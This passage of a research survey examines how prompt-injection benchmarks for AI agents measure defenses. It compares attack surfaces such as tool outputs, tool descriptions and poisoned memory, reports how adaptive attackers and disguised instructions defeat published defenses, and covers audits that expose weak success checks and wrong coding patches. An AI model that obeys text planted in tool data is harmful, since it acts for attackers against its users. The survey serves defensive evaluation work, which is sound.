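Combining benchmarks fills some gaps but not all. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) classifies attacks along nine dimensions with two values each, such as whether the planted text is visible to the user and whether it tries to change the agent's stored memory. Each of the 36 pairs of dimensions has four combinations of values, for 144 in total. Nine benchmarks together missed 19 of these combinations. Of those 19, 15 were among the 36 combinations in which both values were the rarer ones.

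These figures show which combinations nobody has tested. Finding out whether testing them would change anyone's opinion of a defense requires an experiment that varies one condition and keeps the rest the same.

### The same text on two surfaces

Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026), in *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks*, ran such an experiment, with 6,830 attempted attacks on 13 models across AgentDojo's four suites, one for each environment. They gave the agent a tool that the attacker controlled and put the same planted text, byte for byte, in the tool's output in one condition and in its description in the other. The user tasks, goals and success checks also stayed the same.

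| Model | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 8.8% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 29.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.9% | 6.8% |
| Average of all 13 | 37.5% | 31.5% |

Gemini-3-Flash was safer than GPT-4.1 on tool outputs but less safe on tool descriptions. Of the 78 possible pairs of models, 35 (44.9%) changed order between the two surfaces. About half would change order if the two rankings were unrelated, so knowing which of two models was safer on one surface was little help in predicting which was safer on the other. Some of the reversals involve near-ties, however. Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Small, for example, differ by only 0.2 points on tool outputs when the published results are averaged.

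For most models, testing tool outputs alone underestimates the risk only slightly. Sakib and colleagues compared each model's ASR on tool outputs with its ASR on whichever surface was worse. The mean underestimation was 9.1 percentage points, but the median was only 1.4. Without Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5.4, the mean falls to 2.1. These two were also the only models with an ASR below 10% on tool outputs, so a company that accepted any model below that threshold would have approved only the two whose risk the test underestimated most.

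Sakib and colleagues also tested whether a model's weaker surface is predictable. For each model, they used three suites to find the surface with the higher ASR and predicted that it would be the weaker one in the fourth. They were right in 76.9% of the 52 combinations of model and suite, but the published results show that always choosing tool outputs would have been right in 31 of them (60%), with three more tied. Testing each model on its predicted weaker surface gave an average ASR of 44.0%, compared with 37.5% for tool outputs alone and 46.5% for the surface that was actually weaker. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement over tool outputs alone is −1.5 to 18.2 points, which includes zero.

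Predictions for one model based on models from other families did worse than always testing tool outputs. Running five cases on both surfaces and then choosing the worse one worked better, with an ASR of 44.1%. A developer can use this small test to find out whether a second surface needs thorough testing.

The experiment used only two surfaces and one basic attack text, and the text also affects the ASR. On a subset of models vulnerable through tool descriptions, reducing the text to the bare instruction cut the ASR from 42.2% to 21.7%. In a small replication outside AgentDojo, with 160 runs, Gemini-3-Flash was again more vulnerable through descriptions and GPT-4.1 through outputs. But Llama-3.3-70B, which had been much more vulnerable through outputs in AgentDojo, was now more vulnerable through descriptions. A model's weaker surface may therefore depend on the tasks and tools used in the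 test.

Attacks on the two surfaces also require different access. Anyone can send an email that a tool will return, but changing a tool's description usually requires control over the tool. A developer whose users install tools written by strangers needs to test tool descriptions, but one who claims only that a defense stops outsiders who send emails does not.

### Defenses on the wrong surface

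Sakib and colleagues then ran three defenses with three of the models on the banking tasks:

| Defense | ASR, tool output | ASR, tool description | Utility without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 51.1% | 64.6% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 10.4% | 54.6% | 72.9% |
| Spotlighting | 17.4% | 53.9% | 68.8% |
| Tool filter | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.1% |

Repeating the user's prompt after tool calls cut successful attacks through tool outputs by nearly half, but didn't reduce those through tool descriptions. Spotlighting, which puts markers around tool outputs so the model can recognize them as data, barely helped against either kind of attack. The tool filter stopped every attack, but it also stopped the agent from doing much of its work.

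*Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, March 2026), a smaller study, found the same kind of mismatch. It tested four defenses: a filter on what agents write to memory, a detector that examines their outgoing tool calls, spotlighting, and all three combined. Each failed on at least one surface. Every attack on GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek succeeded regardless of the defense when the planted text arrived in a tool's response or passed between agents through shared memory.

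None of the attackers had adapted to the defenses. The detector examined outgoing calls, but the planted text was in incoming data. The memory filter checked only what agents wrote during the session, so it could not catch text that was already in memory when the session began. That limitation doesn't explain why the filter also failed when one agent wrote the planted text to memory for another to read. In 12 later runs with planted text in PDF files, the same filter stopped every attack.

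All 24 attacks on DeepSeek through already-poisoned memory failed, while all eight through tool responses succeeded. Even with so few attacks, the difference is too large to be chance: the 95% confidence intervals for the success rates are 0% to 14% and 68% to 100%. It is less certain that the attack surface alone caused the difference, because the scenarios also differed in which tools the agents used, though all involved the same basic task of summarizing a document and emailing the result.

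These results suggest that the mutant that ignores one surface is realistic. Developers can produce it without making a coding mistake, simply by building a defense for one surface and using it on an agent that has several.

### Other conditions that change the result

In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Tencent tested an open-source framework for building agents. They ran every combination of 16 channels for the planted text, 35 goals, 13 attack methods and two formats for each channel's content (plain text, or a real file that software had to open and read), for a total of 14,560 runs.

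Overall, the attack success rate was similar for plain text (5.1%) and files (6.2%). But for the channel that used characters invisible to a human reader, it rose from 0.0% as text to 25.5% as a file. For chat messages, it fell from 9.5% to 1.3%. A designer who listed all 16 channels but tested them only as plain text would have reported complete channel coverage and missed the worst result.

The type of goal mattered even more. When Ying and colleagues had a language model judge the results, attacks that only had to make the agent output a particular string succeeded 35.7% of the time, compared with 2.5% for attacks that required a harmful action. Changing the mix of goals could therefore substantially raise or lower a benchmark's average attack success rate.

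Chang and colleagues changed several properties at once. They took 40 AgentDojo cases on which GPT-5.6-Luna had an attack success rate of zero, with or without a defense, and had a language model write a variant of each. In the variants, the attack took effect only under a stated condition, stayed on the topic of the user's task, and was meant to change the content of an action or answer instead of adding a new action.

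| System | Successful attacks, original cases | Successful attacks, variants | Utility under attack, variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| MELON | 0 of 40 | 8 of 40 | not listed here |
| PromptArmor | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 90% |
| DeBERTa detector | 0 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 40% |
| CaMeL | 0 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 27.5% |

Seven attacks also succeeded against the agent with no defense. By the rule of five additional successes, the increase is significant for the undefended agent and for MELON, which compares the agent's behavior with and without the user's task. It isn't significant for the other three defenses. The variants revealed differences in security between systems that had looked equally secure on the original cases, but three properties changed together, so nobody can tell which one was responsible.

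### Tool sequences as feedback

Tool sequences are harder to use as a coverage criterion. An agent with ten tools, for example, can make 111,110 different sequences of one to five calls, and most would make no sense. A designer could instead count ordered pairs of consecutive tools, of which there are only 100.

*VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang et al., 2026) uses sequences of tool calls to guide a search for attacks instead of to score a finished suite. It adapts a method from fuzzing, in which software keeps any input that makes a program run new code and tries variations of it. An agent can run much the same code while doing completely different things, so VeriGrey records the agent's tool calls instead of code coverage. If an attack fails but produces a new sequence of calls, VeriGrey keeps it and tries variations of it. Attacks that lead to a new tool or a new transition between tools get more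 attempts.

The researchers gave it up to 100 runs for each of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and counted the share of attacker's goals it achieved at least once. With GPT-4.1, it achieved 70.7%, compared with 37.7% for a simpler search that ignored tool calls. Much of this improvement came from a better way of rewriting attacks. To isolate the effect of the feedback, Zhang, Kang and colleagues switched it off and left the rewriting on:

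| Attacker's goals | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 88.1% | 79.1% |
| Medium | 30.1% | 20.2% |
| Hard | 43.3% | 21.6% |
| All | 70.7% | 59.6% |

The feedback doubled the success rate on hard goals, which usually require more steps. A failed attack that gets the agent to take an unfamiliar first step is apparently a useful starting point.

The choice of search also affected how well a defense appeared to work. On a subset of tasks, repeating the user's prompt after each tool call reduced the simpler search's success rate from 41.2% to 17.4%, but VeriGrey's only from 69.7% to 65.2%. A developer who used the simpler search would have concluded that this defense stopped more than half of the attacks.

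This is good evidence that new tool sequences help an attacker's search, but it doesn't show that a fixed suite with more sequences would detect more faulty defenses. To find out, researchers could compare suites that take the same resources to run but cover different numbers of sequences, and see which kills more mutants.

### Which dimensions belong in the criterion

A dimension belongs in the criterion if changing it alone changes the verdict. Surface clearly qualifies, since changing it moved two models from below a 10% threshold to far above it. Attack technique also qualifies, as the original AgentDojo experiments showed with four attack texts. The form of the content qualifies too, although it wasn't among the five dimensions at the start of this section.

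The case for specification is plausible but less direct. A cleaner experiment would change only whether the user names the payee or leaves the agent to find it in the file, and keep the attacker's goal, text and surface the same. Tool sequence can't be tested this way, because nobody can change what the agent does while keeping everything else fixed. It is more useful as a record of what the suite made the agent do.

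One failed test isn't a good reason to drop a dimension. Across Sakib and colleagues' 13 models, the average ASR on the two surfaces differed by only six points, but some models had very large differences in opposite directions. Reporting only the average would have made the surface seem unimportant. Researchers should therefore look at each model and defense separately before deciding that a dimension doesn't matter.

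These experiments can't reveal a dimension that nobody thought to vary. Sakib and colleagues learned nothing about images, for example, because all their attacks used text. Chang and colleagues accept that their nine dimensions are not exhaustive and suggest two possible additions: whether planted content arrives as text, image or audio, and whether it spreads between agents. Coverage of 100% means that a benchmark includes everything on a chosen list, but the results don't show how much the list leaves out.

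Documented attacks can supply missing dimensions as well as realistic faults. To test how complete a list of dimensions is, designers could build it from attacks published before a certain date and check whether it can describe later ones. If several later attacks differ from every listed case in a way the dimensions don't cover, designers should expect more such attacks and add the missing dimensions before reporting a coverage figure.

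## Audits that build something which passes but should not

Measuring coverage reveals gaps only along the dimensions that the designer listed. An auditor can find other gaps by building something that should fail the benchmark, such as a crude defense or a wrong answer, and testing it. If it passes, the benchmark has a gap, and the flaw in what the auditor built shows where the gap is, as with the imaginary defense that deletes only AgentDojo's own attack text.

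The auditor also needs evidence from outside the suite that the solution is bad, because a crude defense that passes might be good enough. With a mutant, the auditor already has some of this evidence, because someone broke it on purpose. Conversely, if a correct solution fails, one of the success checks is probably too strict.

### Turning a benchmark into a list of rules

*Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this logic to audit three agent safety benchmarks: Agent-SafetyBench, AgentHarm and ToolSafety. (It shortens Agent-SafetyBench to ASB, but other papers use ASB for a different benchmark, Agent Security Bench.) Its method, SafeAudit, builds a crude defense from each benchmark by writing a short list of rules that prevents every failure in it. If the benchmark covers most of what can go wrong, these rules should also prevent most failures it doesn't include.

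A language model reads each case and writes a rule, beginning with "MUST" or "MUST NOT", that would have prevented the unsafe behavior. Vague rules, such as one telling the agent to verify all data, did not work.

SafeAudit then picks a small set of rules using greedy set cover. It adds each rule on its own to the agent's instructions, reruns the cases, and keeps the rule that makes the most cases safe. It sets those cases aside, keeps the rule that fixes the most remaining cases, and repeats until none are left. Suppose there are ten cases. Rule A fixes cases 1 to 6, rule B fixes 3 to 7, and rule C fixes 8 to 10. SafeAudit picks A, then C, then B, because B fixes only one case that A doesn't. People then removed rules that repeated each other, which left between 7 and 20 rules for each environment.

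Another model writes 500 new cases by describing 25 ways a series of tool calls could go wrong and turning each into 20 specific requests. In one example, a user asks the agent to forward financial results to the head of billing. The agent finds two people with that title and sends the confidential file to the first, who is an outside contractor.

Finally, SafeAudit runs the new cases with one rule in the agent's instructions, removes those that a judge model labels safe, and tries the next rule on the rest. The published pseudocode uses one rule at a time, so a case that needs two rules together counts as uncovered.

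uncovered rate = cases still unsafe after the last rule / all new cases

These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | Environment | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench | Email | 56.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Agent-SafetyBench | Health | 69.6% | 62.0% | 18.2% |
| AgentHarm | Financial | 12.8% | 8.0% | 16.8% |
| AgentHarm | Social media | 18.0% | 6.4% | 19.6% |
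| ToolSafety | Utility | 78.0% | 30.2% | 34.6% |
| ToolSafety | Web search | 41.6% | 5.6% | 10.2% |

In the email environment, rules that fixed every case in the benchmark still left GPT-4o-mini unsafe in more than half of the new cases. Chen and colleagues summarize their results as showing that more than 20% of unsafe behavior was left uncovered, but the rate for AgentHarm was below 20% for every model in every environment.

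### What the uncovered rate depends on

The uncovered rate is a product of two quantities:

uncovered rate = share of new cases that are unsafe without rules × share of those that the rules fail to fix

Only the second quantity is about the benchmark. A rate of 10% could mean that the agent was unsafe in 20% of cases and the rules fixed half of them, or that it was unsafe in every case and the rules fixed 90%. On five Agent-SafetyBench environments, GPT-5's rates were between 6.6% and 13.4%, while Qwen3-32B's were between 27.8% and 46.4%. The benchmark was equally complete for both models. GPT-5 is safer to begin with, and Chen and colleagues also credit it with applying the rules better to unfamiliar cases. Llama 3.1 8B's rates may be low because a weak agent can fail to complete the harmful action, just as the weakest models in the original AgentDojo experiments seemed to resist attacks.

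The uncovered rate also depends on how the new cases are written. With the same agent, the rate for email was 31.8% when a model wrote the cases in a single step and 56.4% when SafeAudit generated them. SafeAudit prompts its model to discard failures that simple rules would easily block. This is a sensible way to find gaps in a benchmark, but it means 56.4% does not estimate the share of all unsafe behavior that the benchmark misses. A mutation score has the same problem when a model wrote the mutants to survive.

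The judge is another source of error. It is a fine-tuned model with an accuracy of 91.5%. It judges each remaining case again after every rule, and a single mistaken "safe" removes the case permanently. Suppose it mistakes an unsafe run for a safe one 8.5% of the time, independently in each round. Only 34% of the cases that no rule fixes would remain after the 12 rules for email, and 54% after the 7 rules for health. Real errors are probably less independent, but a benchmark with more rules could still look more complete just because its cases are judged more times. A second judge, based on GPT-4.1, lowered the email rate from 56.4% to 45.8% and raised the rate for a banking environment from 37.8% to 43.6%. SafeAudit found more uncovered cases than the simpler method with either judge.

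Chen and colleagues also calculated the uncovered rate for the first 10 new cases, the first 20, and so on up to 100. The rate rose and then leveled off at a value that depended on the environment. They take this as a sign that a larger budget brings the audit closer to full coverage of unsafe behavior. But the rate is a proportion, so it would level off even if the new cases were all variations on one failure. A better sign would be if additional cases had stopped revealing new kinds of failure.

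They compared kinds of failure separately, labeling each case by how the mistake enters, where in the process it happens, and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the uncovered cases had a combination of labels that no benchmark case had. This seems to be better evidence that the benchmark is incomplete than the uncovered rate, although it depends on labels assigned by a language model.

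### An uncovered rate for prompt injection

The users in SafeAudit's new cases are mostly well-meaning or vague, and the harm comes from the agent's own mistakes, so SafeAudit doesn't measure resistance to prompt injection. But a similar audit could work for a benchmark that does, such as AgentDojo.

The auditor would write a rule to stop the attack in every case where it succeeds against an undefended agent. These rules would ideally be code that inspects tool calls and tool outputs, because planted text might persuade the agent to ignore a rule written in plain language. The auditor would then use greedy set cover to find a small set of rules that stops every attack in the suite while keeping utility at or above a chosen minimum.

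If the suite used only one attack text, the procedure could stop after a single rule, "delete this text". The auditor would find this gap before running any new attacks. To look for others, they could ban rules that depend on the exact wording and repeat the selection. The next set of rules might check payees but not tool descriptions.

The auditor would next run attacks from outside the suite, with different texts, surfaces and goals, against the agent with no rules and with all the rules together. Suppose 160 of 400 new attacks succeed without the rules and 60 of those still succeed with them. SafeAudit's formula would give an uncovered rate of 60/400, or 15%. Dividing by the attacks that worked without the rules gives 60/160, or 37.5%, a fairer measure of how much the rules missed. Either figure depends on the choice of new attacks, so along with the percentage the auditor should publish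 the 60 successful attacks, each of which is a candidate for a new case.

### A simple filter with a perfect score

Bhagwatkar and colleagues showed that a simple defense can pass some prompt-injection benchmarks. Their Sanitizer is a model that rewrites tool results using the user's task and a few sentences of instructions. They didn't train the model or adjust the prompt for each benchmark. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the attack success rate was 0% with the Sanitizer, compared with 57.69% for the undefended agent.

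The size of this improvement depends on the baseline. The 57.69% figure matches the one the AgentDojo paper reports for its strongest attack text. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' detailed results, which use an AgentDojo attack that also names the tool to call, undefended GPT-4o has an average ASR of 34.2% across the four environments. As an illustration, weighting the environments by their number of cases lowers this to 23%. The Sanitizer's ASR is practically zero in both sets of results.

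Much more elaborate defenses do no better. The published ASRs on AgentDojo are 0.47% for PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and remove planted text, and 0.95% for MELON. CaMeL, which runs the agent's actions through a custom interpreter with security policies, scores 0.00%. A developer choosing between these defenses would learn almost nothing from their ASRs.

In their abstract, Bhagwatkar and colleagues report perfect security on all four benchmarks, but the Sanitizer's attack success rate on Agent Security Bench was 16.3%. They attribute this to the benchmark, which includes harmless tools among its attack tools and counts any use of them as a successful attack. The Sanitizer doesn't remove requests to use these tools because they are harmless.

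In InjecAgent, attacks on undefended GPT-4o succeeded only 8.3% of the time, which left little for a defense to prevent. The benchmark's "enhanced" attacks, which add more forceful wording, succeeded 3.8% of the time, perhaps because newer models have learned to ignore such wording. Some of the attacker's instructions could also pass for legitimate messages, such as one about giving an emergency vehicle priority at certain intersections.

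### The flaws behind the scores

While testing their defense, Bhagwatkar and colleagues found faults in all three of the prompt-injection benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | Planted text replaces information the user's task requires | Utility under attack is too low |
| AgentDojo | Some checks require an exact change, such as one new message | Utility under attack is too low |
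| Agent Security Bench | The software adds the attacker's tool to the agent's plan | ASR is too high |
| Agent Security Bench | Tools return fixed responses, and the check looks only at which tools the agent called | An agent can score 100% by calling every tool |
| InjecAgent | There is no measure of utility | A useless agent looks secure |
| All three | The attack texts are fixed and easy to recognize | Weak defenses look strong |

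The AgentDojo task of paying a bill from a file has the first of these faults. The planted text replaced the amount and the payee's account number, so no agent could pay the bill, however well it resisted the attack. The repaired version keeps the payment details. In a published example of that version, undefended GPT-4o both sends money to the attacker and pays the bill.

Repairing AgentDojo hardly changed the undefended agent's average ASR, which went from 34.2% to 34.3%, but it changed the comparison of defenses by utility under attack:

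| Defense, with GPT-4o | Utility under attack, original | Utility under attack, revised |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.9% | 72.2% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 69.9% | 79.9% |
| Spotlighting | 66.2% | 75.2% |
| Sanitizer | 68.0% | 72.6% |

On the original benchmark, the Sanitizer seemed to raise utility under attack by seven percentage points. On the revised one, the gain is less than half a point, well within the variation between runs, and Spotlighting overtakes the Sanitizer. Most of the Sanitizer's apparent advantage therefore came from faults in the original benchmark.

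One of the repairs may have made a check too lenient. A Slack task asks the agent to summarize an article and send the summary to Alice. The original check required Alice to have exactly one new message, so it would fail an agent that sent her both the summary and the attacker's link. Bhagwatkar and colleagues print a run that scored zero on the original check and passes the revised one. In the run as printed, the agent sends Alice only the attacker's link and gives the summary to the user. If the printed run is complete, the agent failed at its task and the revised check should not have passed it.

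The repair to Agent Security Bench had a much larger effect. That benchmark has the agent plan its work in steps and choose tools for each. The software then added the attacker's tool to every step, even if the agent had not chosen it. In the revised version, the attacker's tools are still available but the agent makes its own choice:

| Model, no defense | ASR, original | ASR, revised |
|---|---|---|
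| GPT-4o | 67.5% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 62.6% | 52.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.9% | 10.8% |

GPT-4o looked slightly more vulnerable than Llama 3.3 70B before the repair and far less vulnerable afterward. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that most of the original attack successes came from the benchmark's interference. This is clearly true for GPT-4o, but not for Llama. They also found that Llama tends to call every available tool at every step, which earned it a perfect utility score when there was no attack. Some of its remaining 52.9% attack success rate may therefore reflect indiscriminate tool use more than obedience to planted text. Running the revised benchmark with the attacker's tools available but no planted text would show how much.

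Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using InjecAgent and Agent Security Bench results to evaluate security, and use their revised AgentDojo instead of the original.

### Stronger attacks on the same filter

The Sanitizer might really stop every attack, so its zero doesn't prove that AgentDojo is flawed. To find out, Bhagwatkar and colleagues attacked it on the Slack tasks in three stages, moving on only when an attack failed. They began with AgentDojo's own attack, then tried seven kinds of text that disguise the attacker's instruction as routine information. Finally, they told a language model which defense it was attacking and had it revise the text over ten rounds, using the defense's responses.

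| Defense | Existing attack | Added by disguised texts | Added by adaptive attack | Total ASR | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% | 57.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% | 57.5% |

The published AgentDojo results for the Sanitizer and PromptArmor differ by less than half a percentage point, but the gap grows to 45 points under the stronger attacks. The Sanitizer may resist these attacks better because it rewrites the whole tool output, while PromptArmor has to locate the planted text before removing it.

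These totals count a case as lost if any attempt succeeds, and each case got many more attempts than in a normal AgentDojo run, so some of the increase may come from repetition alone. The results are still enough to complete the audit, because they show that the Sanitizer passes AgentDojo's standard attack but doesn't resist attackers who adapt. The 12.5% is evidence against the more modest claim that the Sanitizer stops every instruction in a tool's output. The disguised texts behind that figure were written in advance, so a benchmark could include similar texts and detect this failure without an adaptive attacker.

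### Wrong patches that pass coding benchmarks

Benchmarks for coding agents have the same weakness, and auditors have measured its effect on published rankings. Each of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified gives an agent a description of a problem in an open-source Python project, and the agent writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. A patch counts as correct if it passes the project's tests, but developers wrote those tests to check one particular fix, so they can miss wrong patches.

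*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote new tests, including some for relevant lines of code that no test had run. A model then wrote patches that were subtly wrong but still passed, along with tests to reject them. In one task, the correct patch converts a database password to text. The original tests only used passwords that were already text, so 25 patches from leading agents passed without the conversion.

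The researchers then retested 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place, and all 30 agents changed rank.

They also measured how much each stage contributed:

| Tests added | Tasks in which the new tests reject a patch | Average fall in score |
|---|---|---|
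| Initial new tests | 190 | 10.3 points |
| Plus tests for unexecuted lines | 198 | 11.3 points |
| Plus tests based on wrong patches | 251 | 14.6 points |

Most of the improvement came from having a capable model write more tests. Filling the remaining gaps in coverage added little, but the wrong patches exposed weak tests in another 53 tasks. This fits the evidence from ordinary software that mutants are most useful once coverage is already high.

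Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe to Generate*, audited the same benchmark with a similar system called PROBE. They made wrong variants of each correct patch, and in 385 of the 500 tasks (77%) at least one variant passed all the original tests. Conventional mutations, such as reversing a condition, produced passing variants in only 50 tasks, while a language model produced them in 380.

The researchers wrote 1,014 usable tests based on these variants. The tests lowered the scores of the top ten agents by 4.2 to 9.0 percentage points and changed the ranks of several. When the researchers repeated the test writing and retesting three times, the average drop ranged from 6.2 to 7.1 points, so the result doesn't depend on one particular set of tests.

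Five agents appear in both audits:

| Agent | Original score | Score with SWE-ABS tests | Score with PROBE tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 72.4% |
| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro | 77.4% | 65.4% | 71.4% |
| EPAM AI/Run | 76.8% | 63.8% | 69.4% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 68.8% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 69.0% |

Both audits lower every score and rank Atlassian's agent last of the five. But they rank different agents first, and their scores differ by 6 to 10 points, so neither set of scores is final. Li and colleagues also ran an earlier system, UTBoost, on the same agents. UTBoost rejected 129 patches and PROBE rejected 329, but only 14 patches were on both lists. With so little overlap, a third method would probably find more wrong patches.

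A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The best agent solved only 45.9% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, but Yu and colleagues' new tests lowered scores on a sample of those tasks by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on the easier benchmark. Similarly, a high attack success rate on a prompt-injection benchmark shows that the tested agents are vulnerable, but the benchmark could still miss a faulty defense.

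New tests can also be wrong. Yu and colleagues inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 in which a new test was too closely tied to the reference patch and could reject a correct alternative. They repaired these tests. Even without the 53 tasks, the new tests would reject 1,683 patches, about 15%. Li and colleagues checked for this problem automatically by rewriting each correct patch without changing its behavior, for instance by renaming variables, and discarding any test that the rewritten patch failed. Together with a language model's review, this eliminated 23% of their candidate tests. They then examined 66 of the agents' patches that the remaining tests had rejected and found at most one whose rejection was debatable.

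### Why success checks come first

AgentDojo's checks for successful attacks can also be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) gives the example of an attempt to steal all of a user's unread emails, which counts as successful only if the attacker receives an exact copy of every one. An agent that forwards most of them has done serious harm, but the benchmark records a failed attack. Wang and colleagues found that four of the five benchmarks they surveyed rely mainly on strict yes-or-no checks of this kind, and warn that these make attack success rates too low.

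How strict a measure should be depends on the claim it supports. Alongside the strict measure, *Render Before Reading* reports a relaxed one that counts an attempt at the harmful action even if the agent gets some details wrong. A payment to a mistyped account number doesn't enrich the attacker, so the strict measure is better for estimating losses. But the agent still obeyed the planted text, so the relaxed measure is better for deciding whether a defense prevents that.

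An ASR of zero can also have a cause other than the defense or the check. The same paper found that Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero under its default instructions, often because it put off financial actions when some details were missing. The researchers told it to act without asking for clarification, so that its hesitation would not be mistaken for resistance to the attack.

The effect of a faulty check on ASR is simple to calculate. Let r be the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the check records, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly records as successes. Then

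recorded ASR = s × r + f × (1 − r)

If a check misses half of all successful attacks, a true success rate of 10% is measured as 5%. Broken defenses also become harder to detect. If half of the attacks that reach a mutant's fault succeed, the suite needs 26 such attacks instead of 12 for an 80% chance of killing the mutant.

False alarms can hide a mutant as well. Suppose a check wrongly records success in half of all failed attacks. With 100 cases, it would record about 50 successful attacks against a perfect defense and about 60 against a mutant that lets 20% of attacks through. That difference is not statistically significant. A paired comparison would help if the false alarms always fell on the same cases, but those cases still couldn't distinguish the mutant from the perfect defense.

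Coverage doesn't reveal any of this. AgentDojo's impossible bill-paying cases count toward coverage like any others, although their utility scores under attack can't show whether a filter has deleted an account number the agent needs. A mutation score reveals some faulty checks, because a check that never records a success won't kill any mutants. But other faulty checks raise the score. If a harmless change makes an agent send its summary in two messages instead of one, a check that requires exactly one new message will count the change as a detected fault.

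Designers can test the checks directly with scripts that make a fixed series of tool calls. For each case, four scripts have known answers:

| What the script does | User's task complete? | Attack successful? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | no | no |
| Only the user's task | yes | no |
| Only the attacker's goal | no | yes |
| Both | yes | yes |

For AgentDojo's 949 cases, this would take 3,796 runs, none of which needs a language model. It would have exposed several of the faults described here. For example, no script could pay the overwritten bill, and a script that sent Alice both the summary and the attacker's link would fail the user's task. In Agent Security Bench, a script that chose only the right tools would still register as a successful attack. The designers would have to leave out combinations that make no sense, such as cases in which the attacker's goal prevents the user's task.

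They could add scripts that fall near the boundary, such as one that forwards all but one of the emails, and others that complete the task in an unusual but acceptable way. Until the checks give the right results on these scripts, coverage and mutation scores are limited evidence about the suite. They should also rerun the scripts after every repair, since loosening a strict check can make it accept runs that should fail.

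## What attackers who adapt find after a benchmark is passed

Even when the success checks work, a low attack success rate may only mean that the benchmark's attack texts were easy to stop. To find out, researchers can keep the agent, defense, tasks and goals the same and bring in an attacker who revises the text after seeing how the agent responds. The gap between the two results measures the benchmark as well as the defense:

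gap = adaptive ASR − static ASR

Static ASR is the attack success rate when the attack text is fixed in advance. If static ASR is 5% and adaptive ASR is 75%, the suite missed most of what an attacker could achieve.

Part of any gap may come from attackers making more attempts rather than writing better attack texts. CAISI largely separated these two effects in its tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its staff and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attack texts on some of AgentDojo's Workspace tasks, then ran them on tasks they had held back. The strongest existing text succeeded 11% of the time, and the strongest new one 81%. The new texts also worked in the other three environments. AgentDojo's tasks and tools were good enough to expose the weakness, and the benchmark lacked only stronger attack texts.

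### Twelve published defenses

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defenses. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of them. Two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, are meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave. The other ten are meant to stop prompt injection.

| Kind of defense | Defenses | Adaptive ASR |
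|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, repeating the user's prompt, RPO | 95% or more |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% to 94% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, MELON up to 95% |

These are headline results, and some depend heavily on the agent's model. For eight of the defenses, the researchers used 80 AgentDojo cases and gave an attacking language model up to 800 queries per case. After each attempt, it received feedback on the agent's output and a score from another model. A case counted as lost once any text succeeded. The results for two of the models were:

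| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
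| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

With no defense, the gap between static and adaptive attacks on Gemini is 70 points, so testing with the stock attack text badly underestimated the agent's vulnerability. It also made some defenses look far more useful than they were. PIGuard stopped every static attack that would otherwise have succeeded, but only 29% of the adaptive ones. MELON stopped 11% of the adaptive attacks.

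With GPT-5 Mini, the static column contains no information about the defenses, because the stock text already failed against the undefended model. A developer could have added any of the seven and reported an ASR of zero. (Protect AI's rate isn't directly comparable with the others, because Nasr and colleagues left out some attacker's goals that its filter made impossible.)

The static results were more reliable for ranking systems. On Gemini, PIGuard and MELON had the lowest static attack success rates (ASRs) and the two lowest adaptive ones. The four undefended models ranked in the same order by static and adaptive ASR, apart from a tie at 100%. So a fixed suite can sometimes show which of two systems is weaker, even when it gives a very inaccurate measure of how weak either one is.

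The researchers also held a competition with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes, using 40 challenges based on AgentDojo. Participants broke all 40. The participants and the automated search both attacked 29 combinations of task, model and defense. Participants collectively succeeded on all of them, while the search succeeded on 69%. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, because up to several hundred of them tried each challenge and the search had only one run. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored below the search.

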